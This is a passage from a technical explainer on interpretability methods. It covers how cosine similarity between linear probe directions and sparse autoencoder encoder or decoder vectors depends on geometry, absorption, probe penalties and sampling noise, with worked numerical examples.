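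For a discriminant probe, a researcher can compute the difference in means directly instead of converting the weights. Haufe and colleagues show that converting the weights of ordinary least squares or linear discriminant analysis gives the covariance of each sensor with the label, which for two classes is the difference in means. The equivalence isn't exact for penalised classifiers or for other losses, such as logistic loss, so the converted probe can differ from the difference in means in those cases. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the conversion to one such classifier, the support vector machine.

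Linear discriminant analysis does the opposite conversion, from a difference in means to a reading direction. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that it is equivalent to a variant of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe.

Conversion doesn't help when the concept is correlated with another one in the labelled data, because it brings back a confound that the separator avoids. Suppose feature 2 is present in 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. The difference in means becomes $v_1 + 0.4\,v_2$, or (1.24, 0.32), and its cosine with the wrong decoder vector rises from 0.6 to 0.78. The separator stays at (0.8, -0.6), since the same four activations still occur, but multiplying it by the new covariance gives a multiple of (1.24, 0.32).

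### Why the cosine needs a choice of geometry

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason for keeping the two kinds of direction apart. Suppose we describe the same activations in new coordinates, replacing $x$ with $Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$. A displacement $v$, such as a difference in means, becomes $Av$. A probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give every activation the same score as before. Decoder vectors transform like displacements, and encoder vectors transform like probes.

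If we double the second axis, the vector $v_1$ stays at (1, 0), while the separator changes from (0.8, -0.6) to (0.8, -0.3). Their cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.94, although the concept and the latent have not changed. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can turn probes into displacements consistently under every such change of coordinates. A researcher first has to choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

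This supports matching by kind, but only up to a point. A cosine between two displacements depends on the coordinates too. In the example, the cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and only an exact match keeps its value of 1. The inner product of a probe and a decoder vector, on the other hand, is the same in all coordinates:

$$(A^{-\top}w) \cdot (Ad) = w \cdot d$$

The dot product of a probe direction and a latent's decoder vector is the change in the probe's score per unit of the latent's activation, the quantity used in the argument for the decoder. The dot product is therefore meaningful, and cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates only because it divides by the lengths of the two vectors.

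Another argument for ordinary cosines is that researchers usually train autoencoders to minimize the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. Yao and colleagues note that only rotations and reflections preserve this distance for every possible error, so training on stretched activations would generally give a different dictionary. This gives the ordinary (Euclidean) inner product a special status for the dictionary, even if it has none for the concept.

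### Whitened cosines and the causal inner product

Another remedy is to rescale the activation space so that activations vary equally in all directions, and take cosines there. This rescaling, called whitening, replaces $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes it as one choice of geometry among many. A decoder vector becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}d$ and a probe becomes $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, so the whitened cosine is

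$$\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}\;\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}}$$

The first factor in the denominator is the standard deviation of the probe's score. In the two-feature example, the numerator for the separator and $v_1$ is 0.8 and the two factors are 0.4 and 2, so the cosine is exactly 1. With whitening, the right latent $v_1$ therefore gets 1 and its neighbour $v_2$ gets 0, and this holds at any overlap below 1. Covariance conversion followed by an ordinary cosine would still give the neighbour 0.6.

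The two vectors need opposite corrections, and it is easy to apply the wrong one in code because both vectors are stored as plain lists of numbers. Multiplying the separator by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, as if it were an activation, gives a cosine of 0.86 with $v_1$ instead of 1.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a related geometry, the causal inner product, which uses the model's vocabulary instead of its activations. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector, a row of weights in the output layer. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these scores do not determine a unique geometry, because multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

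Park, Choe and Veitch settle the choice by asking that concepts that can vary independently be at right angles. As *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes it, the inner product of two directions $a$ and $b$ among the unembedding vectors is

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top C^{-1} b$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Directions in activation space need the opposite correction, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) multiplies differences between activations by $C^{1/2}$. A decoder vector would get this second correction. A probe would get $C^{-1/2}$, because it reads an activation just as an unembedding vector does. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits the causal inner product with bringing linear probing and steering into one geometric framework.

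$C$ is practical for matching latents because it comes from the model's weights and needs no labelled data. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so $C$ usually has an inverse. But the argument for $C$ concerns the final activation, which the output layer reads, and researchers often train dictionaries on earlier layers. Yao and colleagues also report an objection by Golechha and colleagues, who argue that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles anyway and that whitening can itself produce right angles. If so, finding unrelated concepts at right angles after whitening is weak evidence that the model arranges them that way.

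### Small cosines in a vision dictionary

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, encountered the problem while comparing concept directions with a dictionary. He used activations from a vision transformer trained to classify images into ten classes, such as automobile and horse. For pairs of classes, he computed two directions, the weight vector of a linear classifier and the concept boundary vector. To compute the concept boundary vector, he paired nearby activations on opposite sides of the boundary between the classes, scaled the difference within each pair to length 1, and looked for the vector with the highest cosine similarities to these differences.

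Walker then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same activations and looked up the latents with the highest cosine similarity to the probe directions. For the direction from horse to automobile, the images that most activated these latents showed features of automobiles, unlike the images for randomly chosen latents. The boundary vectors matched more closely than the classifier weights. All the cosines were fairly small, though they rose in later layers. Walker suspected that the Euclidean inner product was the wrong measure and pointed to work by Park, Choe and Veitch, but he didn't compute cosines with a different one.

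The small cosines in his setup could have other explanations. Each direction ran from one class to another, so it mixed the two. If "automobile" and "horse" had orthogonal decoder vectors of equal length, the difference between them would have a cosine of only 0.71 with either vector (ignoring the sign). The autoencoder also had tied weights, but in the two-feature example a vector halfway between the ideal encoder and decoder directions has a cosine of 0.95 with each, so at that overlap tying alone would lower the cosine only slightly. The dictionary may also have split each class over many latents. We can't tell which explanation is right from the small cosines alone.

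### How well the rule fits trained dictionaries

The rule assumes that the encoder vector is the best linear way to read its feature. Training guarantees this only roughly, because the encoder works with a bias and a non-linear activation function, and the training loss rewards sparse firing as well as accurate reading.

In the model of absorption from the argument for the decoder, a discriminative probe fits the decoder better than the encoder, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The first latent has the decoder vector $f_1$ ("starts with S") and the encoder vector $f_1 - \delta f_2$, where $f_2$ stands for "short". The possible activations are 0, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, so the widest-margin separator for "starts with S" has direction $f_1$. Its cosine with the decoder vector is 1, while its cosine with the encoder vector falls to 0.71 as $\delta$ approaches 1.

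The labelled data matter as much as the fitting method. If feature 2 never occurs in the labelled examples of the two-feature case, the activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the separator is $v_1$. The encoder vector is still (1, -0.75), because the autoencoder learned it from text in which feature 2 does occur. A logistic probe trained on such examples would be better compared with the decoder vector. A strong penalty can have a similar effect, because it moves a logistic probe towards the difference in means.

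Estimating the covariance is harder for whitening than for conversion. Activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and whitening needs its inverse. Converting a probe needs only the 2,304 covariances between the activation's entries and the probe's score. With few labelled examples, however, conversion may add little. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit the labels exactly, and its scores on those examples are then equivalent to the labels. Converting it with the same examples then gives the difference in means.

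Unlabelled text gives a more precise estimate of the covariance, but that covariance may differ from the covariance of the labelled examples. In the case where feature 2 is missing from the labelled examples, the separator already equals $v_1$. Multiplying it by the covariance of ordinary text, where feature 2 does occur, gives (0.34, 0.12) and lowers its cosine with the correct decoder vector from 1 to 0.94.

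Whitening also magnifies small errors in directions where activations hardly vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. A concept's true direction is (1, 0), and the dictionary has learned the decoder vector (1, 0.05). The ordinary cosine between them is above 0.99. Whitening divides each entry by its standard deviation, which turns the decoder vector into (2, 5) and lowers the cosine to 0.37. Adding 0.01 to both variances before whitening raises it to 0.97, but the amount added is another setting that affects which concepts pass.

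A lower score after whitening can also be a useful correction. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives an example in which one dominant direction makes an embedding look like a sum of separate concept vectors when it isn't one. Whitening lowers the measure of fit to 0.51. Without knowing the true directions, a researcher can't easily tell whether whitening has exposed a false match or lowered the score of a good one.

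None of these studies compares ordinary and adjusted cosines on a language model's dictionary, but the cosines between latents' encoder and decoder vectors give a rough idea of how much the choice of vector matters. If a logistic probe pointed exactly along its latent's encoder vector, its cosine with the decoder vector would average about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, and about 0.55 in early layers. The typical concept would then pass a threshold of 0.7 in most layers but fail it in the early ones, despite the perfect match with the encoder.

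## Where encoder and decoder matches disagree

In some trained dictionaries, the encoder and decoder vectors are so similar that either gives much the same result. In others, the choice matters because a concept can pass the cosine similarity test with one vector and fail it with the other.

### Encoder-decoder cosines in released dictionaries

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors have a mean cosine of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B (about 0.55 in early layers) and clearly less in Llama Scope. It also mentions a bimodality in these cosines, which M. Brzozowski had reported separately, so the two vectors may be nearly identical for some latents and very different for others.

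An average of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose a probe direction $p$ has a cosine of 0.9 with a latent's decoder vector $d$, and the encoder vector $e$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $d$. With all three scaled to length 1, we can write

$$p = 0.9\,d + 0.436\,r, \qquad e = 0.8\,d + 0.6\,s$$

where $r$ and $s$ are unit vectors at right angles to $d$. They are the directions in which the probe and the encoder vector depart from the decoder vector. Multiplying out gives

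$$p \cdot e = 0.72 + 0.262\,(r \cdot s)$$

Since $r \cdot s$ can range from -1 to 1, the cosine between the probe and the encoder vector can range from 0.46 to 0.98. A concept that clearly passes a threshold of 0.7 on decoder cosine could therefore pass or fail on encoder cosine. With the early-layer average of 0.55, the range is 0.13 to 0.86, so the encoder score would be lower than the decoder score even at the top of that range.

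Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so if the two departures were unrelated, $r \cdot s$ would be close to zero and the cosine would be about 0.72. The cosine is probably higher for a logistic probe, because the probe and the encoder vector both depart from the decoder vector to cancel overlapping features and should therefore depart in similar directions. A difference in means makes no such correction. It departs from the decoder vector because of correlated concepts and sampling noise, so its cosine with the encoder vector could be above or below 0.72.

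The two vectors can also be related to different tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares encoder vectors with the model's input embeddings to find the input tokens that would tend to make a latent fire, and decoder vectors with the output layer to find the tokens the latent promotes. A latent passes either test if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

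In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer latents pass the decoder test, but more than half pass it in the last layer. The encoder test's pass rate is high in the first layers and close to zero after the first third of the model. In the Gemma models, the two tests' pass rates change similarly across layers, and about a quarter of latents pass each test on average. So in an early layer of Llama, a latent that detects a particular word may have an encoder vector that clearly relates to the word and a decoder vector that doesn't.

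Part of this contrast comes from the models rather than the dictionaries. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has a separate matrix for each. In Llama, the two tests therefore differ in both the latent's vector and the token vectors it is compared with. A probe trained at the dictionary's layer avoids this problem, because both the latent's vectors are compared with the same direction.

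### Do the two vectors pick the same partner?

A low encoder-decoder cosine would matter little if both vectors still led to the same match. The closest large-scale evidence comes from matching the latents of one dictionary with those of another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine.

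The encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. They tended to be high when both vectors matched the same partner, and both were usually low when the partners differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both vectors matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, which was true of 42% of latents. Matching every latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave essentially the same share. Nearest-neighbour matching is closer to the probe test, which also lets several concepts match one latent.

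O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, made a similar comparison between dictionaries trained on different text. They trained a dictionary on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and matched the Gemma Scope latents to it by encoder and by decoder. Most latents with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine. A smaller group matched different latents by encoder than by decoder, but O'Neill and colleagues show this group only in a plot and don't give its size.

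*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines agreement as the fraction of latents for which the two matchings select the same partner. It proves that the matchings agree in the limit if the learned vectors converge and different features stay a fixed distance apart. However, the proof assumes that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors converge to the two vectors of the same underlying feature, which is a large part of what a researcher would want to establish.

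These comparisons suggest that the choice between encoder and decoder vectors rarely changes a strong match between latents. They are weaker evidence about matches with probes, because a probe has only one vector. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.55, and another dictionary contains an exact copy of the latent. Comparing the two encoder vectors would give a cosine of 1, and so would comparing the two decoder vectors. But a probe that pointed exactly along the decoder vector would have a cosine of only 0.55 with the encoder vector.

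### How absorption separates the two scores

Absorption pulls the two scores apart in a predictable way. Take the earlier two-feature construction with absorption complete ($\delta = 1$) and a probe along $f_1$, "starts with S". The general (parent) latent then has the encoder vector $f_1 - f_2$ and the decoder vector $f_1$, while the "short" (child) latent has the encoder vector $f_2$ and the decoder vector $f_1 + f_2$. Their cosines with the probe are:

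| Latent | Fires on | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | S words except "short" | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Child | "short" | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The value 0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$, because $f_1 - f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$ both have length $\sqrt{2}$. With a threshold of 0.75, the concept counts as present under the decoder comparison but absent under the encoder comparison. With a threshold of 0.7, it counts as present under both, but a latent that fires on only one word also passes the decoder comparison.

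Chanin and colleagues found that training produces this arrangement. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million samples built from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one feature cleanly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorption pattern for those two and left the other two unaffected.

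The gap grows with the number of exceptions. If $n$ different words each have a latent that absorbs the first letter, the parent's encoder vector is $f_1$ minus $n$ other directions, and its cosine with the probe is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n}}$$

The encoder cosine is 0.5 for three words and 0.33 for eight, while the decoder cosine remains 1. Neither cosine measures how often the latent fails. If the eight words are rare, the parent still fires on almost every S word, and the encoder cosine greatly overstates the problem. If they are common, the parent fails often despite its decoder cosine of 1.

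In language models, an absorbing latent usually has a much lower decoder cosine than the 0.71 in this example. Latent 1085 has a decoder cosine of 0.12, so the component of its decoder vector orthogonal to the probe direction is about eight times as large as the component along it, whereas the example assumes the two are equal.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that the difference between encoder and decoder vectors might help detect absorption, but they warn that it could have other causes. Overlapping features are one such cause. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.6, a latent that recovers its feature perfectly has an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.8 without any absorption. That is also the typical value in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a cosine of 0.8 alone is little evidence of whether a latent has exceptions.

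### Matches that never fire

A latent can match a concept almost perfectly and still not respond to it. Bal tested for this in a synthetic model where he knew the true feature directions, so the results don't depend on the quality of a probe. The model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, dropping the 10 least important and representing the other 22 well. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations. A good one kept the 4 largest latents on each input, and a deliberately degraded one kept the 13 largest.

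For each of the 22 features, he found the latent with the highest unsigned decoder cosine. He then presented inputs in which only that feature was active and recorded how often the matched latent fired. After his first experiments, he retrained both autoencoders with a procedure that gives identical results each time on the same system. The re-run gave these results:

| | Good dictionary | Degraded dictionary |
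|---|---|---|
| Features with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, matched latent never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of the matches that never fired | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

The failures were far from the threshold, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them.

The abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77% for features that passed the 0.90 threshold in the degraded dictionary but had a latent that never fired. But the 77% comes from the first experiment and refers to 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including those that didn't pass. According to the body of the paper, one of those 17 passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The comparable figure from the re-run is 3 of 18, or 17%.

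The degraded dictionary's results also changed a lot between experiments. Such dictionaries first recovered about 11% of the features on average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, but the figure was 82% in the re-run. Bal says the new procedure led to different weights, and he treats the fact that the overall pattern survived as a check on its robustness. A change this large makes it hard to rely much on any percentage from the degraded dictionary. The study is also the work of one independent researcher, and the re-run used only one training run per dictionary.

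The failures in the good dictionary occur because unsigned cosine matches one latent to two nearly opposite features. Features 1 and 8 have a cosine of -0.9998, and latent 78 is the best match for both. It points along feature 1 and fires every time feature 1 is present. When feature 8 is present, the latent's input is negative, so the autoencoder sets its output to zero. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way. Better training would not help, because a latent that fits feature 1 more precisely also has an unsigned cosine closer to 1 with feature 8.

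The degraded dictionary had three failures of this kind and signs of a different problem. Under TopK, a latent with a good decoder vector can fail to fire because other latents have larger activations. Bal attributes most of the failures in his first experiment to this competition. One borderline match, with a cosine of 0.924, passed the threshold on Windows but never fired. On Linux, tiny rounding differences kept it from passing.

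In the degraded setting, the autoencoder could use 13 latents to reconstruct an activation with only 8 dimensions, even though fewer than two of the 32 features were active on average. Many combinations of latents could therefore give nearly the same reconstruction, so training only weakly favored the latent that pointed along the feature. This setting was extreme, since dictionaries for language models normally use far fewer latents per input than the activation has dimensions.

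In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a milder gap in a larger synthetic test. They drew 3,072 feature directions at random in 768 dimensions, so near-opposite pairs were very unlikely, and made about 60 features active on each input. A ReLU autoencoder learned decoder vectors with an average cosine of 0.983 to the true directions, but its latents' activations correlated with the true feature strengths at only 0.833. They then kept the decoder fixed and solved for the best activations separately on every input. This raised the correlation to 0.975, which shows that the encoder had missed much of what the decoder vectors could represent.

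With about 9,000 features, a TopK autoencoder learned poor decoder vectors, with an average cosine of 0.227. Solving for better activations did not improve the correlation, which stayed at 0.048. Good decoder vectors thus seem necessary for a latent to track its feature, but they don't guarantee it. Choi and colleagues then train dictionaries without an encoder, solving for the activations on each input instead. Latents in these dictionaries can be matched only by their decoder vectors.

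### Signed and unsigned cosines

In Bal's re-run, all five matches that never fired pointed in the opposite direction to their feature. A signed cosine would have given them values near -1 and rejected them. Switching from decoder to encoder vectors would probably not have helped if he had still ignored the sign. Latent 78 fires on feature 1, so its encoder vector has a positive inner product with feature 1 and a negative one with feature 8. If that vector is close to the line the two features share, its unsigned cosine is also high for both.

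Ignoring the sign can also hide a better match. An autoencoder can add only positive amounts of a decoder vector, so latent 78 can't reconstruct feature 8, and other latents have to do that. Even if one of them had a cosine of 0.99 with feature 8, an unsigned search would still pick latent 78, whose absolute cosine is 0.9997. Bal concludes that the dictionary learned one latent for each shared line. But he does not report the best signed match for features 5 and 8, so we can't tell whether the dictionary lacks a latent for these features or the search missed one.

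The sign matters less for steering, because a researcher can subtract a decoder vector as easily as add it. When Bal pushed latent 78 in the negative direction, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. But the latent didn't fire on inputs with feature 8, so it was useless for detecting the feature, and removing it on those inputs had no effect.

The signed cosine is the safer choice for detection. The sign also reveals shared latents without further experiments. If two concepts have the same best-matching latent but with opposite signs, that latent can fire for at most one of them when they appear separately, unless its bias or the rest of the activation overrides the sign.

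### The census of GPT-2-small

Bal applied the same checks in his GPT-2-small run, which used a dictionary for layer 8. Seven of the 83 concepts reached the threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on the positive prompts. That is 14%, but with so few matches, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from less than 1% to almost 60%.

The latents that did fire had fairly weak effects. Bal removed each matched latent and compared how much the scores changed for tokens related to its concept and for tokens related to the other concepts. The median ratio over the seven was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. A ratio of 1 would mean removing the latent affected its own concept no more than the others. In the re-run of the synthetic test, the median for the good dictionary was 134. The two medians aren't directly comparable, because the synthetic test used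 exact feature directions and much simpler outputs, but the GPT-2 matches are clearly much weaker evidence that the latents stand for their concepts.

Latent 14149 was the best match for eight unrelated concepts, with unsigned cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Two other latents were each the best match for five concepts, and another was the best match for four. Together, these four latents account for 22 of the 83 concepts. At least one of the seven concepts that passed the threshold must have done so by matching latent 14149, since that latent's highest cosine was well above the threshold.

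The same few latents came up in three sets of concepts, with 33, 48 and 83 members. When Bal tried a set with many prompts that differed only in the country name, collisions became more common and fewer concepts passed. He suggests the shared wording made the probe directions more similar. The final set uses more varied prompts for this reason.

Bal lists several possible explanations for the collisions. The dictionary may have too few separate directions for these concepts, latent 14149 may really respond to many topics, or the probe directions may be at fault. Some of the eight probes point along latent 14149 and others point against it. If the concepts all shared a real property, such as being about a specialised subject, their probes would probably all point the same way. Noise from using only 16 prompts could produce this mix of signs if activations vary strongly along the latent's direction.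 Checking whether the latent fires on the positive prompts for each of the eight concepts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Using cosine to make a shortlist

Because of these results, some researchers use cosine similarity only to find candidate latents, and they count the concept as present only if the latent also fires on it. After a cosine match, Bal recommends encoding the positive examples and measuring how often the latent fires. He then recommends removing the latent to test whether it is suitable for monitoring the concept, and adding its decoder vector to test whether it is suitable for steering. He advises repeating these checks whenever the dictionary is retrained, because a latent's behaviour is specific to one training run.

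The firing check needs little compute and would have caught all five failures in the re-run. But a latent that fires on every input would also pass, so a useful check has to compare how often the latent fires on positive and negative examples.

Chanin and colleagues use cosine in a limited role when they measure absorption. They look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which the main latents for a letter don't fire. They then find the latent whose ablation most lowers the model's score for the correct letter. They count this as absorption only if the latent's effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025. This cosine threshold excludes little more than latents unrelated to the probe, so most of the evidence comes from the ablation.

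*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers comparing dictionaries report how many matched pairs of latents have similar effects on the model's output, as well as how many have a high decoder cosine. In its tests on DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs with similar effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

A shortlist includes only latents with a fairly high cosine, so it would omit absorbing latents such as 1085. It also saves less work than it seems to, because encoding an example gives the activations of all latents at once. A researcher who plans to check firing anyway could therefore rank the whole dictionary by how well each latent separates positives from negatives. The cosine is more useful when the next step is slow, such as removing latents one at a time or reading the texts on which they fire. It can also help when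 there are few labelled examples, because some of the many thousands of latents will separate a handful of examples by chance.

These disagreements arguably matter little for clear concepts. In the first-letter experiments, a sparse classifier and cosine similarity selected nearly the same latents. In the comparisons between dictionaries, matching by encoder or decoder vectors usually gives the same partner when the cosines are high. Most matches in the GPT-2 census were weak, though, with cosines below 0.5 for 76 of the 83 concepts. A researcher could reasonably trust the best match when its cosine is far above the rest and use the other checks for doubtful cases.

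That reply holds for which latent to choose, but a latent that is easy to identify can still detect the concept poorly. Chanin and colleagues found that none of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the logistic probe in classifying first letters, even though the best latents were easy to identify. The chosen latents tended to miss many correct tokens in dictionaries with a low L0 and to fire on many wrong ones in dictionaries with a high L0. One dictionary also had two latents aligned with the probe for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. A classifier that used two latents did much better than one that used only one, so keeping only the best match would have missed part of the concept.

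## How much the probe direction depends on how it was trained

Two researchers who agree on what "starts with S" means can get different probe directions for it if they choose different penalties, examples or datasets. The same latent then has a different cosine similarity with each direction. Probe accuracy rarely reveals this problem, because many directions separate the same examples about equally well. When Walker rotated trained concept vectors in small two- and three-dimensional examples, the classification loss stayed fairly low over a sizeable range of angles.

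### The penalty on large weights

A logistic probe minimises its classification loss plus a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the squared length of $w$. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$\alpha\,w = \sum_i s_i\,g_i\,x_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for positives and -1 for negatives, and $g_i$ is the probability the fitted probe assigns to the wrong label on example $i$. Fitting the intercept $b$ makes the sum of the $g_i$ over the positives equal the sum over the negatives. A logistic probe is therefore always a difference between two weighted means, in which examples with larger $g_i$ get more weight.

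A very heavy penalty keeps $w$ close to zero. The probe then gives every positive the same score, so $g_i$ is the same for all positives, and likewise within the negatives. Because the weights are equal within each class, $w$ points along the ordinary difference in means.

If a plane can separate the classes and there is no penalty, the loss has no minimum, because lengthening a $w$ that separates them always lowers it. The length of $w$ therefore grows without limit. As it grows, $g_i$ shrinks much faster for examples far from the boundary than for those close to it, until only the closest examples affect the direction of $w$, which approaches that of the widest-margin separator.

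In the earlier example of two features with an overlap of 0.6, changing this setting alone moves the cosine of a perfect decoder vector from 1.0 with a heavy penalty to 0.8 with none. The cosine can also change while $\alpha$ stays fixed, because the classification loss is a sum over examples and the penalty is a single term, so the same $\alpha$ matters less as the dataset grows. The table gives the result for $\alpha = 1$, the default in the scikit-learn library, on datasets made of equal numbers of exact copies of the four possible activations.

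| Labelled examples | Cosine with decoder vector | Cosine with encoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 40,000 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The copies weaken the penalty relative to the loss without adding information about the concept. This change alone makes the probe match the encoder vector instead of the decoder vector.

The units of the activations have the same effect, because multiplying all activations by $k$ is equivalent to dividing $\alpha$ by $k^2$. The activations of Sadeghi and Becker's Llama and Gemma models differ in average variance by a factor of at least 400,000, so the default penalty could be heavy in one and negligible in the other. Many researchers therefore standardise first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The resulting weights apply to standardised activations, so researchers have to divide each weight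 by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing the probe with a latent's encoder vector.

For real activations, the classes are often separable because there are more dimensions than examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained unpenalised logistic probes for 148 concepts, such as dog, car and building, on activations of the image classifier ResNet50. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, every probe classified its training set perfectly. The loss then has no minimum, so the choice of optimiser affects the result. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction, while Adam, which adapts its step sizes, gave clearly different weights.

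Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that logistic and difference-in-means probes were nearly identical when trained on 10 data points but differed when trained on 50. The formula for $w$ suggests that this is because a few examples in a space of very many dimensions tend to be about equally far from the boundary, so they have similar $g_i$ even without a penalty. With more examples, some are harder to classify than others, and the two directions diverge. In *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, Carmichael and Marron (2017) prove the related result that the support vector machine in many cases amounts to a "cropped" version of the difference in means, or of the direction on which all training examples of a class fall on one point.

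Whether a finding about directions appears can depend on the penalty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared probes for sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, with probes for other kinds of falsehood. In Llama models, the two sets of directions were less similar in the chat version than in the base version it was trained from. In two pairs of Qwen models, the same difference appeared only with a penalty of $\alpha = 1$, not with the value of 0.0001 used in the main experiments.

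Researchers usually choose the penalty by how well the probe classifies. Ying and colleagues tried six values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ and kept the one that performed best across datasets. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried a similar range and also judged the results by classification. Classification performance is a sensible criterion for a detector, but it doesn't determine which direction to compare with a latent.

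### Sampling noise

A difference in means has no penalty to set, but it still depends on which examples are in the sample. Suppose the true class means are a distance $D$ apart, and examples of each class vary around their mean with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The mean of $n$ examples has an error with variance $s^2/n$ per dimension, so the difference between two such means has an error with variance $2s^2/n$. Over all dimensions, the squared length of this error is about $2ds^2/n$. In a high-dimensional space the error is nearly at right angles to the true difference, so the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

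$$r = \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}}$$

For 768 dimensions and a gap of $D = 8s$, this gives:

| Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | Cosine between two such probes | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 99.98% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.95 | above 99.99% |

The accuracies assume Gaussian noise and a decision boundary halfway between the true means. With eight examples per class, as in the GPT-2 census, the probe is 60 degrees away from the true direction and still classifies almost 98% of new examples correctly. A decoder vector pointing exactly along the true direction would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the probe. The actual angle in GPT-2-small may be larger or smaller, and it probably varies between concepts.

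Activations vary more in some directions than in others, but the formula still holds approximately if $ds^2$ is replaced by the total variance within a class. The probe's error, however, lies mostly along the few directions in which activations vary most, so a latent aligned with one of those directions can have a high cosine similarity with many noisy probes, whatever their concepts are.

### A ceiling from split halves

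Nobody knows the true direction for a real concept, so $r$ can't be computed directly. But it can be estimated from two probes trained on separate examples. Each has the same true difference plus its own error. The errors are independent and so nearly orthogonal to each other, which leaves an expected inner product of $D^2$. Dividing by the two lengths gives

$$c = \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2ds^2/n} = r^2$$

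The cosine between the two probes is therefore about the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction, as the third column of the table shows.

To apply this, a researcher splits the labelled examples at random into two halves, computes a difference in means from each, and takes the cosine $c$ between them. Since a single split can be lucky or unlucky, it is better to average over several. A perfect latent would then have a cosine of about $\sqrt{c}$ with a probe from one half. For the probe trained on all examples, which has half the error variance, the ceiling is

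$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1 + c}}$$

With 100 examples per class in the case above, each half has 50 per class, and the probe directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.68, which gives a ceiling of 0.90. A best match of 0.45 would be half of what a perfect latent could reach. With eight examples per class, the ceiling is 0.5, so a best match of 0.45 would be close to the highest we could expect.

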